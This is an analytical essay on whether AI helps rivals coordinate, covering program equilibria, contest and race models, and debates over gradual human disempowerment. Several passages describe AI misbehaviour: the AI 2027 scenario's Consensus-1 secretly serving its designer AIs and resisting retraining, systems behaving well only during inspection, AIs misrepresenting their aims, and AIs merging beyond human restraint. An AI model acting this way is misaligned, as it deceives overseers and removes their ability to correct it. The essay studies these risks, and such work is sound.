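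In the earlier example, two AI developers get 3 each if both pause and 1 each if both race, but a developer that races alone gets 4. Each now lets a program make the decision. Developer B's program compares A's program with its own text, pauses if the two are identical, and races otherwise. A then has the following options.

| A submits | B's program | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| an exact copy of B's program | pauses | 3 |
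| a program that always races | races | 1 |
| a program that always pauses | races | 0 |
| the copying program with one comment added | races | 1 |

A's best choice is the exact copy, and B faces the same options. Mutual pausing is now stable, even though the game lasts only one round, without later punishment. A can no longer race while B pauses, because any change to A's program also changes what B's program does. Mutual racing also remains stable, since a developer facing a program that always races cannot get a payoff above 1.

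The last row shows how fragile the arrangement is. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a single irrelevant comment is enough to stop the programs from recognizing each other. Two rival developers are unlikely to write identical software unless they agree on every character first.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without being identical. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such design in detail. This program pauses only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will pause. Two of these programs will both pause if they search for a proof for long enough, even though each one's decision depends on the other's.

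If a short enough proof of the statement "both programs pause" existed, both programs would find it and pause, making the statement true. This much can be proved from the code. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a system able to prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and both programs find it and pause. A developer cannot exploit such a program by racing, because a sound proof system never proves that a racing program will pause.

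Programs can also run each other instead of proving things about each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study this approach in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. It treats two programs alike if they act alike, even if their code differs. If each program always ran the other, the simulations would never end. One solution is for each program to pause without running the other in, say, one case in a hundred, and otherwise to run the other and copy what it does. The chain of simulations then eventually stops by chance. A developer that always raced against such a program would get about 1.03 on average, still far less than 3.

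Real developers would see only part of each other's software. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a precise or vague belief about its opponent. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation to remain stable, and it also led to more cooperation when successful programs gradually displaced unsuccessful ones. Partial access may therefore be worth having, although the experiments used small formal programs rather than companies. For companies to commit in the same way, their managers would have to give software real control over their data centres and be unable to take it back when racing looked attractive.

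### Sharing secrets on conditions

Programs that only promise to pause do nothing about hidden information. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton address this by modeling agents that can commit to reveal private information only to agents that have made suitable commitments of their own. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, this leads to efficient outcomes without a mediator.

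In the earlier example, state A doesn't know whether B's cost of war is 0.05 or 0.3. Suppose it is 0.05, but B can prove this only by revealing defence plans that expose a weak point. If A exploited the weak point, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 70%. B would then expect only 0.25 from war and might have to concede nearly three quarters of the territory. B therefore stays silent, A demands 0.8 of the territory, and they fight. With conditional disclosure, B's software shows the plans to A's software only if A's software is bound to ignore the weak point and offer an even split. Each state then gets 0.5, whereas B expected 0.45 from war and A expected 0.4.

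This is an advance on ordinary diplomacy, in which people can't be made to forget a secret they have seen. But it works only for information the other side can check, such as a state's plans or accounts, and not for how badly its leaders want a province. Smarter AI might make more facts checkable, but it might also produce better forgeries.

A confidential mediator could achieve something similar with less trust between the parties. Both developers would send their true positions, encrypted, to a language model running on hardware that even its operator cannot inspect. The model would output only whether a deal is possible and on what minimum terms, then delete everything. If the talks failed, neither developer would learn how badly the other had wanted a deal. The model could also process conditions written in plain language, such as an exception for safety research, which older cryptographic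 methods handle badly.

Secrecy doesn't make the parties honest, and the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved applies even to a perfect mediator. A party could also misuse the mediator to learn the smallest share its rival would accept. If B's minimum is between 0 and 1, A can find it to within 1% by submitting seven false positions and noting which ones produce a deal. Limiting the number of attempts would prevent this, but it would also end some talks that only needed another round.

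### Merged goals and a jointly built enforcer

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2019 that AIs may be able to coordinate much more easily than people can, for example by merging into a single agent with combined goals. Suppose one successor replaced the two developers' AIs and valued both developers' results equally. It would have both developers pause, because their results would then total 6, compared with 4 if only one raced and 2 if both did, and there would be no second party that could cheat.

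The difficulty now comes before the merger, when the AIs have to agree on how much weight each set of goals gets and each gains by seeming harder to satisfy than it is. Dai's idea also fits a machine with explicit, readable goals better than today's language models, whose aims developers can only infer from behaviour and partial study of their internals. If researchers learned to read those aims reliably, greater capability would make merging easier. Until then, a more capable AI could be better at misrepresenting its aims.

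*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, contains a political version of the merger. The United States and China have their most advanced AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty between them. In one ending, enforcing the treaty takes priority over any later order or attempt to retrain the system. That would solve Acemoglu's problem, since even the rulers who signed could not back out, but it would also prevent them from correcting a mistake.

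The scenario's other ending shows what such a mistake could look like. Both powers supervise the building of Consensus-1 and check it for backdoors, but the AIs that design it are loyal to neither country, and it serves their goals instead. The two governments verify that neither has cheated the other but don't notice that both have lost control. The scenario is fiction and provides no evidence about how likely this outcome is, but it illustrates how an assumption behind program equilibrium could fail, namely that each program serves the player who submits it.

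### Verifying the verifier

The copying program protects developer A only if A knows that the program B displayed is the one controlling B's data centres, and that B has no hidden data centres and no way to override the program. States can count missile silos by satellite, but they can't detect copies of a program that way. And if the program is a large neural network, A can have all of its billions of parameters and still not know what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

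If A sends its own AI to inspect B's, A can trust the report only if the inspector is aligned with A and competent enough to notice a well-hidden flaw, so A has to establish both first. B has to be sure that the inspector won't copy its trade secrets or tamper with its systems, so B needs to inspect A's AI too. If they ask a third AI to vouch for both, they have to check that one as well.

As AI advances, whole AI systems seem likely to become harder to verify, because a more capable system has more ways to behave well only during inspections. Small components could become easier to verify. A skilled AI could write a short program that measures how much computing a chip has performed, along with a proof that the program does nothing else. Ordinary software can check the proof, and that software can be simple enough for engineers on both sides to examine themselves, so neither side has to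 trust the AI. An agreement about measurable things such as computing power therefore looks more feasible than one about an AI's goals.

### Racing to commit first

A side can also use commitments to get better terms for itself. In the earlier example, one form of pause is worth 3.5 to A and 2.5 to B, and the other is worth the reverse. If A visibly binds itself to race unless it gets the first form, B's best reply is to accept 2.5, since racing would bring only 1. B can use the same tactic, so both have a reason to bind themselves as early as possible. If they do so at the same moment, both must race and each gets 1.

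*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger that agents racing to commit first will do so before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other. Intelligence can be a handicap, because an agent that correctly predicts its rival's stubbornness has a reason to give in, which rewards the rival for being stubborn. Faster AIs would leave people less time to intervene.

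Better commitments could reduce the conflict. Developer A could write a program that demands A's favourite version unless B's program demands B's just as firmly, in which case both accept a coin toss. Each developer then has an expected payoff of 3. Capable AIs should find such fallback rules more easily than people do, and both sides gain if they adopt one early. But a developer that thinks it can commit first expects a payoff of 3.5, so it has less reason to accept a coin toss.

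When the parties disagree about what is fair, there may be no obvious rule for dividing what they dispute. Suppose again that each side is equally likely to win a war, and that both know it would cost A 0.1 and B 0.3. Both would then prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8 to fighting. A can propose that both gain equally compared with war, which gives it 0.6. B can propose that the division follow their military strength, which gives A 0.5. Both rules are consistent and easy to defend, and greater intelligence would help each side defend its own. It would also make the cost of deadlock clearer, and the two might settle on 0.55. Choosing a rule would be easier before either side knew which one favoured it, but they usually know by the time a dispute is serious enough to need a treaty.

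## Models of competition when everyone's capabilities grow together

When rivals can't agree on terms, they keep competing. Many who expect this to continue argue that AI will help all sides about equally, leaving their relative positions unchanged. Economists have a simple model of what would happen if capabilities spread in proportion to what each party already has, though whether they do is an empirical question.

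### Contests for a fixed prize

The economist Gordon Tullock set out the model in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), which is still cited in work on AI races such as *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In a Tullock contest, each party spends money to win a prize and can't recover that money whether it wins or loses. A party's effective effort is its spending multiplied by its capability, and its chance of winning is its share of all the parties' effective effort. Tullock was thinking of contests such as lobbying, but *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes that a standard model of a patent race is equivalent to a Tullock contest if the firms are patient.

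Suppose A and B are equally capable and spend *x* and *y* to win a prize worth *V*. A wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*), so its expected gain is *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. An extra dollar of spending adds *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² dollars to A's expected winnings, so A keeps spending until this equals 1. B does the same, so they end up spending equal amounts. Setting *y* = *x* gives *V*/(4*x*) = 1, so each spends *V*/4.

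If the prize is worth 100, each therefore spends 25, wins half the time, and comes out 25 ahead on average. If A spent 20 or 30 while the other still spent 25, A's average gain would fall slightly, to 24.4 or 24.5. Together they spend 50 competing for the prize, which is half its value.

Now let A's capability be *a* and B's be *b*, so that A wins with probability *ax*/(*ax* + *by*). The same reasoning gives *Vaby*/(*ax* + *by*)² = 1 for A and *Vabx*/(*ax* + *by*)² = 1 for B. Both conditions hold only if *x* = *y*, and each party then spends *Vab*/(*a* + *b*)². If AI multiplies both capabilities by ten, the top and bottom of this fraction both grow a hundredfold, so spending stays the same. Each party's chance of winning also stays the same.

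A lead does change the result, as the figures for a prize of 100 show.

| A's capability relative to B's | Each spends | Total spent | A's chance of winning | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 to 1 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 67% | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| 10 to 1 | 8.3 | 16.5 | 91% | 82.6 | 0.8 |

If A has a 10-to-1 advantage, total spending falls from 50% to about 17% of the prize. B would have to spend ten times as much as A to have an equal chance of winning, which isn't worth it, and A can spend less because B is little threat. A 2-to-1 advantage reduces spending only slightly. Competition eases substantially only when one side is so far ahead that the other has nearly lost.

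AI may also make the prize more valuable. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) points out that in a Tullock contest where each unit of effort costs the same, a more valuable prize raises spending but not spending as a share of the prize's value. In a different contest the paper describes, each further unit of effort costs more than the last, and that share rises with the prize.

Adding contestants uses up more of the prize. If *n* equal rivals move at the same time, together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, or 90% with ten rivals. If they move one after another, five to ten are enough to use up nearly the whole prize, according to *Optimal Sequential Contests*.

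### The deal that the contest leaves out

The contestants in this model can't talk to each other. If they could, two equal rivals could agree to spend nothing and toss a coin for the prize. Each would then expect 50 instead of 25, a combined gain of 50. If negotiating and enforcing the agreement costs 60, they will compete instead. If AI cuts that cost to 10, agreeing leaves them 40 better off in total, even though their relative strength hasn't changed. Proportional growth in capability can therefore make an agreement worthwhile without changing the contest itself. This is probably the best reply to the formal argument for those who believe in AI-assisted bargaining.

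The deal depends on enforcement, however. If B keeps its word and spends nothing, A can spend 1, win for certain and come out 99 ahead. A lead also shrinks the gain from a deal. At 10 to 1, A won't accept less than 82.6 and B won't accept less than 0.8, which leaves only 16.5 to divide.

Tullock's model has other gaps. It treats all effort as waste, whereas a race to build AI also produces useful software and medicines. It ignores harm to outsiders. It also has only one round, so competitors cannot earn a reputation for restraint.

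### Races in which speed costs safety

Tullock's contestants can lose only money, but *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can also cause a disaster. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

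A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, the formulas give the following risks.

| What each team knows | Safety level it chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| no one's capability | 1 | 0 |
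| its own capability | half its capability | 33% |
| both capabilities | for the leader, the size of its lead, up to 1 | 42% |

A team that knows nothing has no reason to lower its safety. Lowering it by 0.01 would raise the team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but would also cause a disaster in 1% of the half of races it would have won anyway, which cancels out the gain.

A team that knows it is weak will win only if the other team is even weaker, so it has little to lose by taking extra risk. With a capability of 0.5, it sets its safety at 0.25.

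When both know everything, the danger comes from close races. Suppose A's capability is 1.6 and B's is 1.3. If A set its safety above 0.3, B could overtake it by dropping most of its own precautions. So A stays at 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity would let A raise its safety to 0.6, because losing would then matter less to B.

So AI tools that revealed everyone's progress could make a race more dangerous if the racers had no agreement that the tools could help verify. But Armstrong and colleagues find that when enmity is low and capability matters little, a race can be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. That model is compatible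 with the finding that openness can make a race more dangerous. A firm that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but a firm that holds back only as long as its rival does needs to see what the rival is doing.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues also gives some reason to doubt that proportional growth changes nothing. If both teams' capabilities double, to 3.2 for A and 2.6 for B, the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.6, and A can maintain twice as much safety without falling behind. The result differs from Tullock's because this model subtracts one score from another, while Tullock's divides one effort by the total. But if AI also doubled the head start that a team gains by skipping precautions, the danger would return to its old level. The argument from proportional growth therefore needs the rarely stated premise that AI multiplies the rewards of cutting corners as much as everything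 else.

People in a laboratory race behaved somewhat like the weak teams in the model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and were more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had done so. The game was simplified, and company boards may act differently, but the result gives some reason to worry about laggards as well as leaders.

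Gan combines the two kinds of model. Three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all three have at stake. Each gets the full benefit of its own speed but considers only its own share of the added danger. In the main example, companies that race take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule binding all three to the pace that is best for them jointly would extend this to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partway, so most of the benefit is lost.

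These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the competition until the companies raced at that speed. The example shows how much a common rule could help if the scenario is roughly right, but it isn't independent evidence for the scenario.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every company published its findings immediately, all would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. Equal growth alone doesn't have this effect. If A and B both become ten times as productive, A can still overtake B by spending more, whereas with immediate publication A's extra spending would advance both equally. Gan adds that companies publish late and keep some research private, so open publication in practice would fall well short of this ideal.

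### Automated firms and their owners

In all these models, the competitors are people or companies run by people. Andrew Critch, who studies the risks of many interacting AI systems, has asked what happens when the companies run themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) quotes a version of his scenario that he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, firms automate their internal work because it makes them faster, and they come to prefer trading with other automated firms because those deals close sooner. A supplier whose managers spend three days reviewing each contract loses its customers to one that replies in a second.

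Eventually the automated firms can supply each other with everything they need. Critch and Russell call this closed loop a "production web". It no longer depends on human workers or customers, so the firms have no market incentive to protect people, and in the end the web harms them. The people in the story had many chances to slow the process down, but never agreed on when or by how much.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Critch in 2021 that such stories would basically not happen if each AI were well aligned to its principal. He pointed out that the shareholders in the scenario stop receiving any profit from firms they still nominally own. Nobody with a loyal and competent AI would choose that, so the shareholders must have accepted less loyal AI in exchange for greater capability. Christiano concluded that better alignment techniques would help directly by making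 that trade less tempting. He expected well-aligned AIs to face much the same coordination problems as people do.

Critch answered that firms look for a system reliable enough to serve their own stakeholders and keep their competitive advantage, not the most reliable one they can get. He thought this standard could be far lower than the one humanity needs. Christiano doubted that the two of them could settle how alignment affects the timing of deployment, and Critch agreed to leave the question open.

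Christiano's reply works better when the harm falls on the owner who makes the choice, as when a shareholder loses control of a company, than when owners harm each other. In Alexander's story of the fish farms, a filter costs its owner $300 a month and saves that owner only $1. A perfectly loyal AI would advise the owner to disconnect the filter, unless it could arrange a binding contract with the other farms. So Christiano must assume either that most of the damage hits the decision-makers personally or that loyal AIs will be good at making such contracts. Critch must assume that owners will keep failing to agree even after the danger has become obvious, and that automated firms will be able to do without people entirely.

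### Keeping one's share

Two years earlier, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) supposed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain about as much. If an AI grows rich by building factories, people with aligned AIs can build factories too. On this assumption, a group that starts with 90% of the world's resources would end up with roughly 90% of the influence. Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments and discussed several ways it could fail.

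Wei Dai thought the premise hid a conflict, because an AI that defers to its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, while an unaligned AI plans for the long term without that restriction. A user who can't understand a subtle strategy can't tell an AI to copy it. Christiano replied that the user's wishes could be as broad as making money and keeping the user in control of it, and that the AI could work out the details. Dai suspected him of assuming narrow wishes when he argued that such an AI is safe and broad ones when he argued that it can compete. Christiano denied this and said he meant what users would want on reflection, but other participants still found the idea confusing.

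Even if the assumption holds, it implies only that people keep their share of influence. For example, two equal rivals in a Tullock contest copy each other and each keep a 50% chance of winning, but together they spend half the prize's value.

Carlsmith builds on this difference to separate two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch treats as one. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. Arms races are the standard case, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about them, because all the parties would like to stop and better technology may help them commit to stopping. In the second, one side's values give it an advantage that the other side can't copy without giving up its own values.

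His main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would let a coloniser reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something, even something as pointless as making paperclips, would refuse, so the locust would get ahead by burning it.

Bargaining doesn't help here because the locust likes what the other side wants to prevent. In the earlier example of two AI developers, a joint pause is worth 6 in total and a joint race is worth 2. If B also got 5 from racing for its own sake, the race would be worth 7 in total, and A couldn't offer B enough to make it stop.

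Carlsmith lists milder versions of the same problem. Decent agents may refuse to lie or cause suffering, and they may have to protect fragile human bodies or stop to reflect while others act. He separates these problems from the question of whether people can compete as workers, and he says plainly that they cannot. People could have AIs do the work while human values still directed it, just as a parent can hire a guard to protect a child. But those values might still be at a disadvantage.

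He considers stopping such agents from arising or growing powerful, but finds this remedy frightening because it could require control over who may reproduce, build weapons or settle space. He also doubts that a world of locusts would be entirely worthless, because they would need intelligence and perhaps consciousness to win. His argument requires that ruthless values bring a real advantage and that somebody holds them. He has no measurements of either, and much of the argument concerns space travel in the distant future. The first of his two problems seems more pressing for the next few decades, and it is the one that AI-assisted bargaining might solve.

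### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if every AI did what its owner asked. They write that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today largely because these systems need people to run. If AI removes that need, competition will push each system away from human interests.

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. People earn wages and spend them, so firms mostly produce what people want. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep humans in charge of decisions to lose business to firms that hand those decisions to AI. Wages would then shrink, and consumer spending would have less influence on what firms produce. People might still live comfortably on investments or state benefits while AI systems direct more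 and more of the economy. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy.

States depend on citizens for taxes and for soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's oil states, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A state that relied on human soldiers and planners might fall behind its rivals, so even a government that valued its citizens would feel pressure to replace those soldiers and planners with AI. The oil states are evidence that governments may ignore citizens they need less, but they don't prove that this is inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

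The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep such an idea going. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Because people made Sydney famous, the example shows that a pattern can persist in machines but not that it can spread without people.

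Attempts to fix one system may weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power. But they depend on the state for that income, and the state no longer relies on their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also use their wealth to lobby against limits on it.

The argument doesn't require any firm or state to pull ahead, since all of them could stay exactly level, as in a Tullock contest with equal growth, while each replaces its people to keep up. It does require that AI becomes better and cheaper than humans at nearly everything, including management and policing, and that people fail to use their remaining power to change the rules in time. Whether leaders would notice the danger and stop is a separate dispute. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that local limits would last, because a country that restricts AI gives up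 wealth that others will take. They do list AI delegates among the possible remedies, along with tools for collective bargaining.

Ownership may not protect people, even though those who own the AIs would also own what the AIs earn. Kulveit and colleagues cite AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a very strong position. The example is suggestive, but the aristocrats could have bought shares in factories, and an owner with a good AI adviser might be quicker to make a similar investment.

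### Competition that favours cooperation

Millidge is more optimistic about competition itself. He observes that plankton compete as fiercely as anything on Earth, in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for others, so specialists survive. When one species becomes very common, others benefit from evolving ways to exploit or resist it, which limits its success. Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker parties form a coalition against anyone who threatens to dominate.

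He also argues that human kindness is a product of competition. Groups whose members helped each other beat groups whose members didn't, and anger at cheats helped sustain cooperation. On this view, Alexander was wrong to expect fierce competition to destroy everything people value, because it produced much of what they value.

Millidge thinks that this works only under certain conditions. The parties need roughly equal power, something to gain from working together, repeated dealings in which they remember who cheated, and good enough communication to organise. AIs could meet several of these conditions better than people do. They could exchange internal states directly instead of using language, keep perfect records of each other's behaviour, and perhaps inspect each other for deceit. An AI ruler could also delegate to copies of itself, while a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might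 try to overthrow him.

The same abilities could undermine the result. An AI that could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit it would have no need for a general habit of honesty. Millidge considers it quite possible that, if cooperation became easy enough, the AIs would merge into a single mind that nobody could restrain.

His condition of equal power fits oddly with the Tullock contest, in which equal rivals waste the most by fighting (half of the prize), though this also gives them the most to gain from a deal. A party with a tenth of its rival's capability has little to offer or threaten. This matters most for people who don't have capable AIs of their own. Humans cooperate extensively with one another but still run factory farms, because pigs can't join a coalition or punish anyone who breaks a promise. Competition among AIs could produce a very cooperative society without giving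 its members any reason to include us. Millidge acknowledges that humans might be sidelined, and suggests making as many AIs as possible share human values and linking human brains directly to AIs. The first suggestion depends on Christiano's premise that alignment works, and the second needs technology that doesn't yet exist.

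## The argument about leaders with truthful AI advisers

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would stop gradual disempowerment in time, because whoever holds back gives up wealth that others will take. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) makes the most direct reply, which is that AI would warn leaders, who would then agree to stop. He calls the post very rough notes from a couple of days' thinking, and parts of it read that way, but some of the paper's co-authors answered it in detail. Their exchange addresses whether rivals who understand their situation would stop competing.

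### A few dozen people at the top

Davidson accepts that AI could end human wages and give states less reason to look after their citizens. But he doesn't see how it would disempower the few dozen people who run the United States, China and the leading AI companies. Such a small group is easier to coordinate, and governments can regulate the companies. The leaders also deal with each other repeatedly, which can make cooperation stable. If researchers have solved alignment, each leader can get a truthful AI adviser and will want one. The adviser will warn them that they are about to lose their power because of the race, and AI can help them reach an agreement. He thinks that if the talks failed, leaders could still sit in a bunker while their AI delegates competed, then take control of the winnings.

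So he thinks a ruinous race either requires misaligned AI or ends with a few people still in charge. He considers it coherent for everyone to lose power even if AI is aligned. But he guesses, without deriving the figure, that this is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Repeated dealings help less than Davidson implies if cheating takes a long time to discover. In the earlier example of two AI developers, continuing to pause was worthwhile if the chance of a further round was at least one in three, but that assumed each would notice cheating after one round. If it takes four rounds to notice, the chance has to be at least 76%. Faster detection may therefore help Davidson's argument more than wiser advice would. Even with instant detection, permanent racing is also stable, so the leaders still have to move from racing to pausing.

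His conclusion is also narrower than the hope that AI will solve most collective action problems. He expects economic power to become highly concentrated, and the dozens of leaders he describes could end their race without giving anyone else a say, which would still leave most people disempowered.

### Voting to stay in charge

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, holds a related view that relies less on agreement between rivals. He expects people to ask their AIs what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government, and to choose something else if the answer is that humans would lose all control.

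Suppose a company's directors are deciding whether to let an AI run the firm according to a fixed mission statement. Each director asks a personal adviser whether the board could still overrule the AI in ten years. If the adviser says no, the directors vote against the plan to keep their own power, and they don't need a deal with any rival firm to do so. Greenblatt thinks shareholders and politicians would act from the same self-interest, and that courts could deal with the occasional organisation that went wrong.

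He concedes that problems that need coordination may be harder to solve. He also thinks wars and biological weapons could kill a great many people even if some humans stayed in control throughout, and he doesn't expect an ordinary worker to find his view reassuring. But he thinks the problem would mostly go away if people had aligned AI representatives to help them use the power they already have.

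That last condition matters because an AI representative can't bargain with power that the person it represents has already lost. One critic asks what an AI could do for a labourer whom robots outperform at everything. If the labourer still has a vote, the AI can help them use it, but it can't make an employer need them. Another critic asks what happens if a citizen has one modest AI while the government runs tens of thousands of better ones. Greenblatt's remedy therefore has to arrive before people lose their power, and the advisers can't be too unequal.

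### Getting smarter together

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, credits Greenblatt with raising an obvious objection that the paper did not directly address. He agrees that an AI serving one person would at some point start working on the problem for that person. But he and his co-authors claim that even fully aligned representatives won't necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour. He is not certain of this, and says his view depends on whether such problems get easier or harder "as everyone gets smarter together".

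Duvenaud imagines several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, or the more sophisticated ones might rush to commit first, as in the commitment races described earlier. The less sophisticated ones might refuse to sign a complicated power-sharing agreement because they suspect it would eventually ruin them.

The last of these possibilities seems to me the most interesting because the refusal would be sensible. A diplomat that can't follow a 10,000-page treaty drafted by a cleverer rival should assume it contains a trap. If every diplomat became ten times as capable, the cleverer side would write subtler treaties and the weaker side would read them better, so the suspicion could remain. It would fade if diplomats improved much faster at checking treaties than at hiding traps in them. The parties might also accept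 a smaller gain from a simpler treaty that both could understand.

In Duvenaud's other example, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human advocates who sincerely represent them, but other people and organisations in the city care only about their own growth and security. The advocates can see what is happening, but they can't always earn money as freely as people without monkeys to look after, so over time they become a small and weak constituency. Companies bid enormous sums for the land and the government taxes it. Even the monkeys with investments eventually have to sell, and then they run out of money for rent.

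He invites readers to say where the comparison fails. One weakness is that he assumes the humans are independent and not owned by any monkey. In a world of aligned AI, people would presumably own the AIs and the companies in the "city". Davidson, answering a similar comparison with monkeys, points out that no part of the human economy exists to supply monkeys with goods, whereas an AI economy would supply its human owners. The example also works only if serving the monkeys keeps the advocates at a disadvantage for as long as they do it. If it set them back only slightly, and only once, they could keep up.

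Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life, raises a doubt much like Duvenaud's. Humanity had about 7.5 billion brains when he wrote, by his count ten times as many as in 1800 (the usual estimates imply seven or eight times), yet people still find it hard to coordinate even when they agree on goals. This is only weak evidence about AI advisers, because each additional person also brings their own interests to the negotiation. An adviser that serves an existing party adds intelligence without adding another set of interests.

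### Advice that leaders don't take

In the comments on Davidson's post, a co-author of the paper agrees that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asks why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers today. Most heads of government can already get good advice. If they ignore it because they prefer flattery, or because the adviser belongs to the wrong faction, they may ignore a cleverer adviser too.

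Davidson replies that the type of loss may matter. He thinks advisers might fail to give enough warning of a future much worse than the one people could have had, but he finds it less plausible that they would fail to warn of everyone's death. That seems right, and it narrows his argument again. Leaders would probably act on a clear warning that they were about to die or lose everything, but they could much more easily put off acting on a warning that their grandchildren would have less influence than they might have had.

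Another critic of the adviser argument points to climate policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has given governments detailed warnings backed by a broad scientific consensus. This is close to what an oracle would provide, yet governments' joint response remains too small.

The comparison does show that knowing the facts isn't always enough. A country that bears 2% of the world's climate damage saves itself only 20 cents by spending $1 to prevent $10 of damage worldwide. A truthful adviser serving only that country would be in the same position as the fish farmer's loyal AI, and would advise against spending the dollar unless other countries were bound to do the same.

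Davidson's argument involves far fewer leaders than there are governments in climate talks, and the loss he has in mind would fall on those leaders personally. Climate policy is therefore better evidence about harms that leaders can pass on to others, including many of the harms from an AI race. The attempts in 2026 to slow AI development are a closer test of how these leaders behave.

The need for speed may also leave leaders less time to take advice. One of Greenblatt's opponents argues that, as in Critch and Russell's story of automated firms, a company that waits for its managers to decide can't compete. Greenblatt answers that he never expected people to make every decision themselves. They could hand the decisions to an AI that serves them, and would only need to ask, at some point, whether the arrangement protected their power. This is a good answer for daily business, but it works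 less well if the arrangement has to be in place before anyone can tell whether it is safe.

### Kings and the institutions that served them

Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, works at the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague. In his comments on Davidson's post, he argues that the person nominally in charge of a large state or corporation often serves it more than they control it. He expects an institution's AIs to serve the institution.

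He sees a dilemma in the claim that a government's AIs will be aligned. If they are aligned to the United States government as a whole, the human officials will end up approving whatever the AIs propose. If they are aligned to the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which citizens and much of the state would resist.

Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AIs' goals. He also asks why AIs that served the state wouldn't pursue its formal aims, such as protecting its people. Neither question resolves the dilemma. A president can get private advice from an AI unconnected to the government, but that doesn't give them the authority to retrain the government's systems. Courts, legislators and rival departments would each want a say, and for good reason. But in Kulveit's picture, those people could object too, so the institution would need to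 overcome opposition from many informed humans rather than one.

Davidson and Kulveit disagree about wealth in a similar way. Davidson expects people to keep their capital and let AIs invest it, while competition drives the AIs' own earnings down to the cost of running them. Kulveit answers that property and taxation depend on the state, so people would depend on the state more than they do now. Davidson thinks they already depend on it completely. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf adds that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. On this view, people could become more dependent on the state even if property law didn't change.

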